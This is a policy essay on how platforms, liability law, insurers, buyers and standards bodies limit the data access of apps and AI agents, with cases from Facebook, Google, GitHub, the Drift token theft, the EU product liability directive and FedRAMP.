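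Between 250,000 and 270,000 people agreed, and for each of them the app collected data on roughly 200 friends, or 50 to 65 million people in total. Half of the participants initially refused when they saw the consent screen. The organisers then added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifiable information, but it collected each participant's Facebook ID, which links directly to their profile.

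After the press reported on the data in December 2015, Facebook demanded that the companies delete it. They certified that they had, but the FTC found that someone still held the data or models built from it. According to exhibits filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2024), Facebook announced on March 16, 2018 that it had suspended Cambridge Analytica, and the Guardian reported a day later that 50 million profiles had been harvested. *Facebook Says Millions More Users Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (Segarra, 2018) reported that by April 4 Facebook had raised the estimate to as many as 87 million.

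| Date | Restriction | Before or after the March 2018 disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | New apps can't collect friends' data; Facebook reviews requests for certain data | Before |
| April 2015 | Most existing apps lose friends' data | Before |
| April 2018 | More interfaces need Facebook's approval; apps can no longer request political views, relationship status and similar details; an app loses access to people who haven't used it for three months | After |
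| April 2019 | Facebook can revoke permissions an app hasn't used for 90 days | After |
| July 2019 | FTC settlement requires developers to justify the data they receive | After |

The restriction that would have stopped Kogan's app came before the scandal, but it exempted existing apps, including his. Other exemptions lasted longer, and more than two dozen developers privately kept access to friends' data after April 2015, a few of them until June 2018.

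*An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) set out the April 2018 changes, which dealt mostly with other excesses, such as apps that could read posts and comments from any public Page. According to *Cracking Down on Platform Abuse* (Facebook, 2018), Facebook was already working on some of the changes, partly because of new European data protection law, and the scandal sped them up. Facebook added the 90-day rule a year later and also barred apps from requesting data that didn't improve what the user got from the app (Facebook, 2019).

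In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. According to the FTC (2019), this was the largest penalty ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. The FTC could seek a penalty because Facebook had allegedly broken the 2012 order; it normally can't obtain one in a first case of this kind. The main charge was deception, so a platform that openly described equally broad permissions might have avoided that charge.

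The new 20-year order dealt with permissions more directly. Each developer must certify every year what it uses each type of data for, and Facebook must cut off access to any type the developer doesn't account for.

### Google's restricted scopes

At the start of 2018, before the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Google began Project Strobe, a review of outside developers' access to Google accounts and Android phones. Smith (2018) announced the first results in *Project Strobe* on October 8. The review had found a bug in the social network Google+ that let apps see profile details people had shared only with friends. The bug may have affected up to 500,000 accounts, and as many as 438 apps may have used the faulty interface. Google found no evidence of misuse, but it kept only two weeks of logs, so it couldn't determine which users the bug had affected.

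Google decided to close the consumer version of Google+ and to change how apps request access to data in its other products. An app requesting access to both a user's calendar and documents would have to show a separate dialog for each, so the user could grant one and refuse the other. Only apps that directly improved email, such as mail programs, backup services and customer-management tools, could request consumer Gmail data. On Android, only the app a user had chosen as the default for calls or texts could request call logs or text messages, with a few exceptions such as backup apps.

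The Gmail rules covered what Google calls restricted scopes, which include reading mail. Wen (2018), in *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem*, gave the timetable:

- From January 15, 2019, developers had to submit their apps for review, during which Google would require a narrower scope if one was enough.
- After February 22, apps whose developers had missed the deadline could not gain new users.
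- After March 31, Google would revoke those apps' existing grants.
- By the end of 2019, existing apps that handled Gmail data on their own servers had to pass a security assessment.

Unlike Facebook in 2014, Google made existing apps follow the new rules or lose their access. The security assessment includes an attempted break-in and checks that the developer deletes data when users ask. It tests how well the developer protects mail, but not how much mail the developer needs to see.

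Developers pay for the assessment themselves. Google estimated the cost at $15,000 to $75,000 depending on the app, according to a developer who quoted the estimate in the forum thread *If we move our server to google cloud*. The Register (2019) reported that the cost could be higher and would recur every year. James Ivings, whose small company made an app for unsubscribing from mailing lists, told The Register that the charges were "well beyond our means" and would probably force the company to close. GMass, which sends bulk email through Gmail, complained that the fee would prevent side projects.

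The fee is hard on small developers because it doesn't depend on how many users an app has. A $15,000 fee comes to $15 per user for an app with 1,000 users and 1.5 cents per user for an app with a million. A developer can avoid the fee by giving up restricted scopes or, under the original rules, by keeping the mail on the user's device. That exception may have narrowed. loknload (2026) complained in *What happened to Local App Gmail API access?* that Google had demanded an assessment for a phone app the developer described as local-only.

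Security review costs may have fallen since 2019. Nylas' *Google OAuth Security Review* said renewals could cost less than a first assessment, and Google later divided apps into tiers and gave credit for existing security certificates. Apps that handle restricted data through a server still need a yearly assessment, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*.

Google enforced the rules. GMass' *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit* describes how Wordzen, an app whose developer had skipped the assessment, kept the full-mailbox scope for a while, then lost it in January 2020.

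The best evidence that requests narrowed comes from phones. *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* (Ahn, 2020) reported that the number of Android apps accessing text messages and call logs fell by 98% after the new policy, and that the remaining 2% needed the data for their main function. Ahn didn't give the number of apps, and Google was judging its own policy. Even so, a fall that large is hard to explain without the rule, and it suggests that most of those apps could work without the data. It doesn't show that the Gmail assessment worked, because the phone policy relied on limiting which kinds of app could request access.

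### GitHub's two kinds of token

GitHub added a narrower kind of personal access token and left the old kind in place. People create these tokens as keys for scripts and other programs, without going through a consent screen. The original kind, now called "classic", has coarse scopes. GitHub's *Introducing fine-grained personal access tokens* (October 2022) announced a new kind with many more permissions to choose from. Each new token worked for only one organisation or account and had to expire, and an organisation's owners could require approval before anyone used one on their code.

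GitHub's new fine-grained tokens stayed in public preview for 29 months. Early in the preview, organisations had to opt in (GitHub, 2022), so a cautious programmer might have been unable to use a narrow token at work. Two years in, GitHub made expiry optional for fine-grained tokens and let administrators set separate maximum lifetimes, from one to 366 days, for fine-grained and classic tokens (GitHub, 2024). A company could therefore push its staff towards the new tokens by setting a very short limit for classic ones.

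GitHub made fine-grained tokens generally available on March 18, 2025. Millions of people had used them by then, but GitHub (2025) acknowledged that many organisations could not fully adopt them during the preview, because GitHub offered no support commitment and might make changes that broke existing software. After the release, a fine-grained token still couldn't cover several organisations at once, call the interfaces for software packages and automated checks, or contribute to a project where the token's owner was an outside collaborator, so anyone who needed one of those functions had a good reason to use a classic token. GitHub said it aimed to let organisations "eventually" disable classic tokens.

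GitLab made fine-grained tokens generally available in 2026. GitLab's *Limit credential exposure with fine-grained personal access tokens* (2026) says that a user can describe a job and have GitLab's AI assistant suggest the permissions for it. Existing tokens keep working unchanged, so the new type does not reduce the access of broad tokens already in use.

### One break-in, hundreds of customers

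The 2025 theft of Drift's tokens exposed a risk that none of these reviews had removed. Drift is an AI chatbot that Salesloft sells to businesses for their websites. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held the resulting OAuth tokens. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From August 8 to at least August 18, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts.

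Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attackers needed neither a flaw in Salesforce nor a customer's password. They had also taken refresh tokens, so the short life of access tokens gave little protection.

Customers were slow to learn what had happened. On August 20, Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. Salesloft didn't tell them in the notice that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) made the theft public on August 26 in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Two days later, they warned that it extended beyond Salesforce and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

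Like Drift, a company that supplies AI agents holds tokens for many customers, often covering more services per customer. Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss at each of Drift's customers, but not the number of customers exposed. Limiting that number would require storing each customer's tokens separately, or having services refuse tokens sent from unfamiliar computers.

### Which remedies worked

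The clearest successes came from rules that applied to whole classes of apps. After Facebook withdrew access to friends' data, apps could no longer get it by asking users for consent, and Google's limit on which apps could request text messages came before the 98% fall. The evidence for reviewing apps one at a time is weaker. Facebook began these reviews in 2014 and was still finding abuse four years later, when it tightened the process. Reviewing an app also does little to predict whether someone will steal its tokens after it is approved.

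Permission reviews will be harder to apply to agents, because the developer of a general-purpose agent can claim a use for almost any data. Google announced in 2018 that apps reading mail without the user's regular involvement would carry extra warnings and have to ask for access again at intervals. That rule would suit an agent that works in the background all day better than a review would.

Expiring unused access requires only a record of use, not a judgement about purpose, but Facebook's version had a flaw. If Ben stopped playing a game, Facebook blocked the game from using his token after 90 days. But if his friend Ana kept playing, the game could still use her token to request Ben's birthday, because the software checked only whether Ana was active. This worked if Ben had once shared his birthday with the game and Ana could see it. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support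 of the Order to Show Cause* reports that the error exposed the data of 17.4 million people from 2018 until Facebook found it in June 2020. For 1.6 million of them, apps requested data that changes over time, such as photos. Facebook's lawyer told the FTC (2024) that the company disputed the agency's allegations, but these figures came from Facebook's own submissions.

An engineer on the project wrote that Facebook had made two years' worth of changes in about three weeks, so haste may explain the error better than any flaw in the idea. Expiry also can't recover data an app has already copied, and it wouldn't have protected customers who were still using Drift. For agents, expiry would fill a gap in the Model Context Protocol, whose step-up procedure never revokes a scope. A server could revoke `files:delete` after a day without a deletion, much as Facebook revokes permissions an app hasn't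 used for 90 days, and the agent could request it again if necessary.

The penalty on Facebook changed permissions less than one would expect from its size. It came five years after Kogan's app collected the data, and Facebook had already imposed most of the restrictions by then. The 2012 order, which carried no fine, hadn't ended the sharing. The yearly certification is an improvement because Facebook can't drop it when attention fades, though its effect depends on enforcement. The FTC later said that an independent assessor had found several weaknesses in the privacy programme. In April 2026 the company, now called Meta, was still asking a court to stop the agency from reopening the order, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

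Platforms that narrow agents' access should also learn from the grace period. A year's notice before a permission to read data ends gives anyone who holds it time to copy all the data it covers. Chrome's temporary exemptions for popular plugins did limited damage because the risk from a plugin ended when Chrome stopped loading it. Developers may need the time to rebuild their products, but a platform can cap requests in the meantime, and 33 requests per user in a month would have been easy to spot.

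### When a security rule shuts out competitors

Closing an interface to protect users may also shut out rivals. *Class Action from App Developers Alleges Facebook ‘Weaponizes Its Platform’* describes a lawsuit in which former app developers claimed that Facebook had withdrawn the Graph API to destroy competition and hidden its motives until NBC News published internal documents in November 2019.

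The lawsuit's claims aren't proof, but Facebook's exemptions make them harder to dismiss. While preparing to remove access to friends' data, Facebook assessed whether the affected apps bought advertising or offered it data in return, then let selected developers keep their access. An app's advertising budget would have been irrelevant if the only aim was to protect friends who had never agreed to share their data. The privacy problem was still real, and closing an interface that gave Kogan's app data on 50 million people was justified whatever else Facebook hoped to gain.

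Google's published criteria make its rules more even-handed, but the rules also favour Google. A rival mail program has to pay for a yearly assessment to read Gmail, while Gmail's own app doesn't need to apply for outside access. Wen also encouraged developers to move to Gmail Add-ons, which share a message only when the user acts but run inside Google's product.

To tell whether a platform's limits protect users or exclude competitors, it helps to check whether its partners and its own products follow the same limits, and whether an outsider who accepts narrower access can still offer a useful product. The same questions will apply to Google's plan to make agents use its own Workspace servers, since its Gemini assistant competes with many of those agents.

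## Who pays when an agent misuses its access

The FTC's penalty on Facebook went to the US Treasury, not to the people whose data Kogan's app had collected. Liability rules determine who bears a loss, and so who has a reason to prevent it. In the launch calculation, they help set s, the share of the loss that the firm expects to pay. Anderson and Moore cite a principle long accepted by legal theorists that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

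Suppose an agent's mistaken deletions cost each user an average of $20 a year. The agent maker could prevent these losses by keeping deleted files for two days, at a cost of $3 per user. (Railway announced a similar change a week after the PocketOS deletion.) Users could prevent them only by checking every action, which would take hours. If the maker has to pay for the losses, it will spend the $3 to save $20. If users have to pay, the maker saves $3 by doing nothing. Users won't spend hours checking to avoid a $20 loss either, so the deletions continue. Users would pay $3 more for a safer agent, but most can't tell which agents are safer.

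### Cash machines and chip cards

British banks usually made customers bear the loss from disputed cash-machine withdrawals, yet they spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to moral hazard, the carelessness of people who don't bear the losses from their mistakes. British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became lazy, and "an avalanche of fraud" followed.

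The spending figures alone are weak evidence, since heavy fraud could have made the British banks spend more. The account of how staff treated complaints is better evidence. A bank that dismisses complaints doesn't find out where its system is failing, as it would if it had to investigate or refund each disputed withdrawal.

JPMorgan holds customers responsible for losses their AI agents cause, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). US law may not protect those customers. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits consumers' losses from unauthorized transfers, but generally not when the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made the transfer. That exception fits a relative using a borrowed card, but it is less clear how it applies when an attacker hijacks an agent through prompt injection.

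A second test came in October 2015, when the US card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a criminal can copy onto a blank card, while a chip produces a new code for each payment. Before the change, the bank that issued a card generally paid when someone used a counterfeit copy in a shop. No law required shops to buy new terminals, but under the new rule the loss moved to the shop's side if the card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. The issuer still paid if it hadn't put a chip on the card.

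Many merchants bought chip terminals anyway. Visa counted about 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.1 million by December 2018. At merchants that had upgraded, counterfeit fraud fell by 76% over that period. The rule was easy to apply because both sides could check whether a card had a chip and whether a terminal could read it.

Chips don't protect purchases made by typing in a card number. According to the Federal Reserve's payments study, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud went up, though part of the rise in remote fraud would probably have happened anyway because people were buying more online.

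A comparable rule for agents could charge a service for losses if it offered only full-access tokens, and charge the agent maker if the service offered a narrower token and the agent maker didn't use it. Here too, losses could move to kinds of access the rule didn't cover. If it covered only connectors, developers would have a reason to make agents sign in through websites with saved passwords, where no scope limits their access.

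### When the firm pays for everything

Making a software company pay for every loss isn't necessarily best, because users can also take precautions. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) models a vendor that can spend money on preventing attacks and on finding flaws before attackers do. When the vendor discloses a flaw, expert users can protect themselves at some cost, while ordinary users do nothing. The vendor pays a share λ of its users' damage, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

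Even when the vendor pays for its users' losses (λ = 1), it spends too little on preventing attacks and too much on limiting the damage. It doesn't compensate users for the effort they put into protecting themselves, so it relies too heavily on that effort.

Making an agent's maker liable for the whole loss from misused access could lead it to add approval prompts instead of narrowing permissions. Suppose either measure would prevent a $20 loss. Narrow permissions cost the maker $5 per user. Prompts cost it $1 per user but also take up $8 worth of each user's time, for a total of $9. Narrow permissions are cheaper overall, but a fully liable maker would still choose prompts because it pays only $1 of the $9.

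Lam finds that a minimum security standard combined with partial liability leads the vendor and its users to invest efficiently, whether the vendor compensates users or pays a fine. In 1973, Brown favoured full liability with a defence for cases where the user was negligent. Brown's model gave each side only one kind of precaution, whereas the vendor in Lam's model can also repair its product after release.

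That option makes the vendor more likely to release a less secure product, because later repairs partly replace early prevention. This fits the pattern of shipping broad access first, but the model has only one vendor, leaves out prices and doesn't include attackers who choose their targets strategically.

A company also can't pay more than it has, a problem that Shavell analysed in a 1984 paper cited by Lam. In the earlier launch example, the firm waits only if it expects to pay more than 32% of a $500 million loss, or $160 million. A start-up with $10 million and no insurance can pay at most 2% of the loss, whatever a court orders, so it would still launch early. This limit matters more for the small companies and volunteers who write many connectors than for Google.

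As the launch calculation showed, too much liability can delay a product worth releasing. Uncertainty about what a court will consider careful enough can also distort a firm's spending, a problem Kolstad and colleagues studied in another paper Lam cites.

### What contracts leave to the user

Suppose a bicycle shop pays $20 a month for an agent and asks it to merge duplicate entries in its customer database. The agent's token allows it to delete whole tables, and it deletes the customer list. Rebuilding the list costs the shop $40,000. The shop could try to recover the money from the agent's maker, the company that supplied the model, the author of the database connector or the service that issued the token.

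The agent maker's terms probably limit what it owes. For example, OpenAI's terms for US users in December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. Under a cap like that, the agent maker would owe the shop at most $240, or 0.6% of the loss.

If the agent maker bought its model from another company, the shop probably has no contract with that company. The agent maker could try to recover its own payment from its supplier, but it has little reason to sue over $240.

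The connector's author may have published it under the MIT licence, which many open-source projects use. That licence provides software "as is" and excludes the author's liability for damage. A volunteer who earns nothing from a connector could hardly accept that liability.

The database provider would answer that it carried out a valid request. Cloud companies commonly hold customers responsible for what happens with their credentials. For instance, Amazon Web Services' customer agreement has long made customers responsible for "all activities that occur under your account", except where Amazon's breach caused them.

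The shop therefore bears 99.4% of the loss, although it didn't design the agent, the connector or the service's permissions. It could have kept a backup, or created a database account with narrower access if the service offered one. That is a reason for it to bear some of the loss, but not this much.

The shop could also sue for negligence, which doesn't depend on a contract. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This rule applies to the shop's suppliers, and would also apply to the shop if its own customers sued.

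AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the loss, couldn't have foreseen it or shares the blame with someone else. The law also doesn't cancel liability caps in contracts. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the businesses involved could have divided the risk by contract. That would be a serious obstacle for the shop.

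In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence under existing law. The airline had suggested that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. Because Air Canada ran the chatbot on its own website and the chatbot only gave information, the ruling offers little guidance on how to divide a loss among several companies when an agent misuses a token.

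### The new European rules

People in the European Union will soon have stronger protection, but only for some losses. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage their defective products cause, even if they weren't careless. It counts software, including cloud software, as a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers. A contract can't limit this liability towards the injured person.

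The rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the directive's original date of December 9. An older product could come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially, for example by letting a read-only agent delete files.

The bicycle shop would get nothing, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.

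| What the agent does | Whether the directive covers the loss |
|---|---|
| Deletes a person's private photos | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Deletes photos that the person can download again for free | Usually not, because the person has lost no money |
| Deletes a shop's customer records | No |
| Deletes files that a freelancer uses for both work and private life | No |
| Sends a person's money to the wrong account | No, because this is a purely financial loss |
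| Forwards private mail to a stranger | Not for the leak itself, though medically recognised psychological harm could count |

The directive leaves out much of the damage an agent with a broad token can do, including most damage to businesses, though victims may still have claims under other laws, such as data protection law for leaked mail. The directive does cover small private losses. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that victims had to bear the first €500 of property damage under the old rules, and that the new rules drop this threshold.

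If an agent sold for sorting photos deletes a user's only copies of family pictures, the user's simplest claim is against the company that sold the agent. A company that puts its name on a product counts as the manufacturer even if someone else built it. It also remains responsible for defects its updates introduce.

The user has to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. If the agent sorts photos, unlimited power to delete seems good evidence of this. Showing that a safer competitor exists would not be enough on its own.

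The company can't rely on a warning to make a defective agent safe. Under the directive, manufacturers have to allow for users' foreseeable lapses of concentration, so a hurried click on an approval prompt may not excuse them. An attacker's use of prompt injection doesn't reduce the company's liability if the agent's vulnerability counts as a defect. A court can reduce the compensation if the user was negligent, for instance by ignoring a security update.

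The model company can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. It can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the agent's design, such as the decision to include a deletion tool. If the model company and the company that designed the agent are both liable, the user can claim the full amount from either one, and the companies must divide it between themselves.

A volunteer who wrote the connector outside any business is exempt. If the agent's maker built that connector into its product, the maker is responsible for the connector's defects. The outcome may be different if the user added it, because a manufacturer doesn't take responsibility for an added component merely by making the connection possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it.

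An agent maker could therefore reduce its liability by accepting any MCP server instead of supplying a tested set. This is a poor incentive. The maker would still face some risk, because a court judging the agent's safety must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

The photo service that issued the token would be liable only if its own software was defective. It could again say that it followed a valid request, and the directive doesn't specify how narrow a token must be. A user could argue that people are entitled to expect a recovery period for deleted photos, but courts haven't yet decided such questions under the new rules.

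Proving a defect in an AI system could be very difficult, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the case is still too complex, the claimant has to show only that a defect is likely, without explaining how the system works.

Courts must also presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act's secure-by-default duty could trigger this presumption and make claims easier. Companies can challenge any of these presumptions.

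A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence should rarely work for prompt injection, which researchers have discussed publicly for years, but it might work for a new and unexpected failure. Finland's draft law leaves the defence out, while Germany and eight other countries keep it in some form, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

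These rules take effect through national laws, which most countries were late to pass. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Another twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. Januschewsky found that Austria had only a ministry's draft on December 4. At least four of the 27 countries have adopted their laws, and others may have done so since August, when Slovakia and the Netherlands were well advanced.

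The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have made it easier for businesses as well as individuals to prove that someone's carelessness with AI had harmed them, so it might have helped the bicycle shop. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act sets duties for companies but doesn't establish who compensates a victim, so it only partly addresses the call for liability rules.

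### What insurers will cover

Insurance can let a small company pay for a loss larger than its assets. An insurer that charged more for agents with broad access would also give the company a reason to narrow that access. Anderson and Moore describe the hope that insurers would gather enough data to price security risks accurately.

In 2006, however, they found the insurance market underdeveloped. Cover is expensive because one flaw can hit many customers at once and leave an insurer with a mass of claims. They doubted that Microsoft could buy insurance at all if the law made vendors liable for software risks.

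Agents create a similar problem because many products depend on a few companies' models. A new prompt injection could work against thousands of policyholders in the same week. Insurers couldn't safely rely on AI to test these products. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the systems can miss the same flaws.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of management and professional liability policy.

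The bicycle shop might lack cover even without these exclusions. Standard US general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property, so a business usually needs separate cyber insurance to cover deleted records. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to insurance brokers, warns that the new liability law could leave gaps in businesses' existing cover.

Other insurers cover AI risks under certain conditions. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The policy could help if an update made an agent less reliable, but it might not if the agent had excessive access from the start and deleted a database while performing no worse than in the assessment.

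Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to sell guarantees of agents' results, a business they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Such a company would have to pay for its agents' mistakes, so it would have a direct financial reason to limit what their access tokens allow.

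## What buyers, standards bodies and online services can require of agents

A customer can refuse to buy an agent until its maker limits what the agent can access, without waiting for a court or an insurer to act. Standards bodies can give buyers precise limits to ask for, and online services that hold people's accounts can block agents that don't meet their terms.

### How one buyer's contract reaches other customers

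A large buyer's condition helps other customers only if the supplier changes the product it sells to everyone. Suppose a government agency insists on an extra control, and a separate government version would cost the supplier $3 million a year. The supplier will add the control to the ordinary product if giving it to every customer would cost $1 million in support and lost sales, but will build the separate version if it would cost $10 million.

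FedRAMP, a programme the US government set up in 2011, has led to both shared commercial services and separate government versions. Before federal agencies use a cloud service, an independent assessor tests it against security controls catalogued by NIST, the US standards agency. Services of moderate risk must meet more than 300 controls, including least privilege. Google put its ordinary commercial cloud through the assessment, so its other customers use the same infrastructure that the assessors tested. Slack did the same at the moderate level, but in 2022 it launched a separate version, GovSlack, for government work with stricter requirements.

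In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported estimates of the assessment's cost ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. As with Google's app assessments, large suppliers can afford it more easily than small ones.

A government can also get a change without a contract clause. In 2023, attackers read email at about 25 organisations through Microsoft's cloud. The US State Department noticed the intrusion in detailed logs that Microsoft included only in a more expensive plan. That July, after working with the government's cybersecurity agency, Microsoft said it would give standard-plan customers many of those logs at no extra charge. Microsoft could easily extend this change to everyone because it took nothing away from them. Narrowing permissions is harder because some customers will miss the access they lose.

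### The software attestations of 2021 to 2026

After attackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021 to improve how suppliers develop software. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to use only software whose producers had attested to secure development practices.

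The government published the final form in March 2024. A company's chief executive, or someone they had appointed, had to sign it. The signer confirmed, among other things, that the company built its software in protected environments, required more than a password for access to them and checked for vulnerabilities before release. A company that couldn't confirm a practice could submit a plan to correct the shortfall.

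Companies rarely run one development process for the government and another for everyone else, so this kind of condition should spread more easily than a special product feature. But each company vouched for itself, and the form didn't require an outside check, though a false statement could lead to prosecution or a lawsuit. Signing the form made suppliers document their practices. It is harder to tell how much they changed those practices, because a signature doesn't show what a company was doing before.

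The requirement also exempted software that agencies could obtain freely, which would cover a great many public MCP servers.

In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stronger version, which would have required suppliers to send supporting evidence and the government to check a sample of it. President Trump removed those provisions in June, before they had taken full effect. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the general requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for, saying the old process had put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies may still use the form. Suppliers had faced a government-wide requirement to sign it for less than two years, a short time to change how an industry writes software.

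### What buyers ask for now

Federal rules for buying AI focus on data use and supplier lock-in. OMB's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, directs agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from training models on non-public government data without consent and that make it easier to change supplier. Both terms are useful, but a supplier could meet them and still sell an agent whose access token allows it to delete every record it can reach.

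In August 2025 FedRAMP gave priority to AI assistants with features for large organisations, including central sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, and role-based access. These features let an agency decide which employees may use an assistant, but they don't determine what the assistant may do on an employee's behalf.

Agencies could require more under wording they already have. NIST's catalogue applies least privilege to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well. An agency could rely on that phrase to make a bidder list and justify every tool and scope its agent uses.

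A buyer is better placed than a regulator to judge the answers, because it knows what job it wants done. A furniture company that needs an agent to answer questions about late deliveries can specify that the agent may read orders but not change them. The contract can also say which actions need approval, how soon the supplier must revoke a token after a request, and whether the supplier may add tools without asking, as Google did when an update gave its Gmail server tools for sending email. This works less well for a general-purpose assistant, because even the buyer doesn't know in advance what tasks it will be given.

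Private buyers have begun to press suppliers on integrations. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, head of information security at JPMorgan, published an open letter asking the bank's suppliers to put security ahead of rushing out features and to turn protections on by default. One of his examples was an AI calendar service that connects directly to a company's email. He warned that an attacker who broke into such a service would gain access to confidential data even if the service had a read-only role. Four months later attackers used tokens stolen from Drift to copy customer records.

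Opet's letter isn't a contract term, and it doesn't show what JPMorgan later wrote into its agreements. But the bank is large enough for suppliers to take its demands seriously. A bicycle shop paying $20 a month has to accept the standard product, so it benefits from a large buyer's demands only if they change that product.

### Letting an employer decide

After a company buys an agent, ordinary OAuth lets each employee choose which services it connects to through a consent screen. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, moves that choice to the company's identity system, which manages employee logins.

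Suppose Amira works in accounts at the furniture company and wants her agent to check some invoices.

1. Amira signs in to the agent application through her employer's identity system, as she does for her other work software. The application receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application sends that statement back to the identity system and asks for access to the invoice server. It can also name the scope it wants, such as `invoices:read`.
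3. The identity system checks the company's policy. An administrator has decided that accounts staff may use this application with this server. The system therefore issues a second signed statement, valid only briefly, that names Amira, the application and the server. It can leave out scopes the policy doesn't allow.
4. The application presents the second statement to the invoice server's authorization server, which checks the signature, confirms that the statement is meant for it and issues an access token.
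5. The application attaches the token to its tool calls, and the invoice server checks it each time.

If Amira asks for the payroll server, the request fails at the third step. She has no screen to click through, so the method avoids the inattention that weakens consent screens and approval prompts. When she leaves the company and the administrator closes her account, the application can't get new statements, though tokens it already holds may keep working for a while.

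The extension leaves the server to define scopes and enforce them. If the invoice server offers one scope for both reading and paying, Amira's agent gets both permissions. The server also has to refuse calls that the token doesn't authorize. The identity system doesn't receive the tool calls, and it can't determine whether Amira or a prompt injection led the agent to make one. It also doesn't control the key that a server uses to reach another service.

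The arrangement also doesn't cover a server on Amira's own machine, because such a server takes its credentials from the environment. A programmer who pastes a personal GitHub token into a local server bypasses the administrator.

Central control requires an administrator. Consumers don't have one, and a firm of five people may have a business account with administrator settings but nobody whose job is to use them. The people who rely most on a product's defaults therefore benefit least from central control. An agent maker could partly make up for this by blocking untested servers for consumers, but it would be restricting its own product, and it lacks an employer's separate interest in keeping access narrow.

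### Published standards and enforced ones

NIST, whose catalogue FedRAMP uses, has also started work on agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure them, including how to constrain and monitor what a deployed agent can reach. In February the center announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports standards written by industry, open protocols that let agents and services work together, and research on agents' security and identity.

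A concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, also from February 2026, is the document most directly about permissions. It covers identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and proposes a demonstration project using existing standards, including OAuth and the Model Context Protocol. The center asked how an agent could prove its authority to take a particular action, and how an organisation could apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do. The paper concentrates on agents inside organisations and, like Enterprise-Managed Authorization, leaves consumers for later.

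These documents cover the right questions, but they don't oblige anyone to act. A request for comments collects opinions, and a demonstration project shows companies how they might build something. NIST isn't a regulator, so its guidance becomes binding when someone else requires it, as FedRAMP did by making controls from the catalogue a condition of federal business.

The card industry enforces its own standard in a similar way. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that handle card data. Card networks require banks to make their merchants follow it and can penalise a bank whose merchants don't. The bank can pass the cost on to the merchant. Since March 31, 2025, the standard has required companies to give application and system accounts only the privileges they need. It has also barred companies from writing certain passwords for those accounts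 into program code.

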